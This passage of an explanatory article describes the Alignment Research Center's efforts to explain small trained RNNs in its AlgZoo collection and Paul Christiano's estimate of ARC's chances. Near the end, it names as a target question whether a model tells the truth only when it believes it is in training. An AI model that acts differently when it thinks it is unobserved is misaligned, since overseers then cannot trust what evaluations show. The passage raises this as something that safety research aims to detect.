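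The most advanced case ARC has described is a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. In its 2025 post on competing with sampling, ARC reported substantial progress on this case but no full solution. The advice consists of tables that describe the network as a polynomial, and ARC believes an algorithm can learn them as the network trains. ARC had not found an efficient way to add up the many combinations of these tables.

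The models in *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), show how hard fully trained networks can be to analyse. They are RNNs and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on RNNs that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

The smallest has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. Its two hidden neurons start at 0. In an idealized version that ARC wrote by hand, they update for each new number $x$ by

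$$h_1 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(x - h_1 + h_2), \qquad h_2 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(-x + h_1 - h_2),$$

where both updates use the old values. The network picks the first position if $h_1 > h_2$ at the end, and the second if $h_2 > h_1$. For the list 3, 5, the neurons hold $(3, 0)$ and then $(2, 0)$, so it correctly picks the first position. For 5, 3, they hold $(5, 0)$ and then $(0, 2)$, so it picks the second.

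The trained network has slightly different weights. In the region where it makes mistakes, it compares $a_0 x_0$ with $a_1 x_1$ instead of comparing $x_0$ with $x_1$, and $a_0$ and $a_1$ differ by about one part in 2,048. It therefore fails only when the two numbers are almost equal, which happens for about

$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

of random inputs. This is very close to the measured error rate. The estimate takes only a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. It is a small example of the large gain that ARC expects from structure.

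The next model has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases and produced an estimate that roughly matches the one from sampling. This is the largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands.

The third model has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons. It takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC has worked out what five of the neurons do. Two of them together track the largest number so far. One holds the maximum up to the previous step, and the other holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. On the list 2, 5, 3, the pair holds $(0, 2)$, then $(2, 3)$, then $(5, 0)$, and the sum is always the current maximum. Each of the other three holds the difference between the latest number and a maximum. In two of them, that maximum leaves out one of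 the earlier numbers, which is useful for this task because leaving out the largest number gives the second-largest.

ARC used this idea to hand-build a network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained model have many strong connections, and ARC has not matched them to neurons in the hand-built network. The approximations also become less accurate for more complicated neurons. As a result, ARC has a partial interpretation of the model but no good estimate of its accuracy. Checking every case separately, as for the 10-parameter model, isn't feasible because the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list.

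ARC has posed this as an open challenge and would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger models in the collection. GPT-2 has about 290,000 times as many parameters as the 432-parameter model. Size alone does not predict difficulty well, however. ARC's algorithms work on random networks with hundreds of thousands of weights, where a few statistics summarise what the weights do, whereas the individual weights matter in the 432-parameter model.

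### ARC's chances

In August 2026, Paul Christiano gave ARC a roughly 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. *Returning to ARC* lists those goals as finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, doing this for models trained on real-world data, and using the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. One such question is whether a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

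The plan depends on two assumptions. Christiano is confident of the first, that good explanations exist, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising computational result. He gives less than even odds to the second, that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians both find and explain phenomena by hand. Gradient descent finds much more complicated behaviours, and the hope is that it can find the explanations too.

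The results so far count somewhat against the second bet. Training found the weights of the 432-parameter model automatically, but ARC's researchers have not managed to explain them despite substantial effort. However, they analysed that model largely by hand, while the bet is about an automated search that follows the network through training, which ARC is still trying to design. Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months (between February and August 2027).
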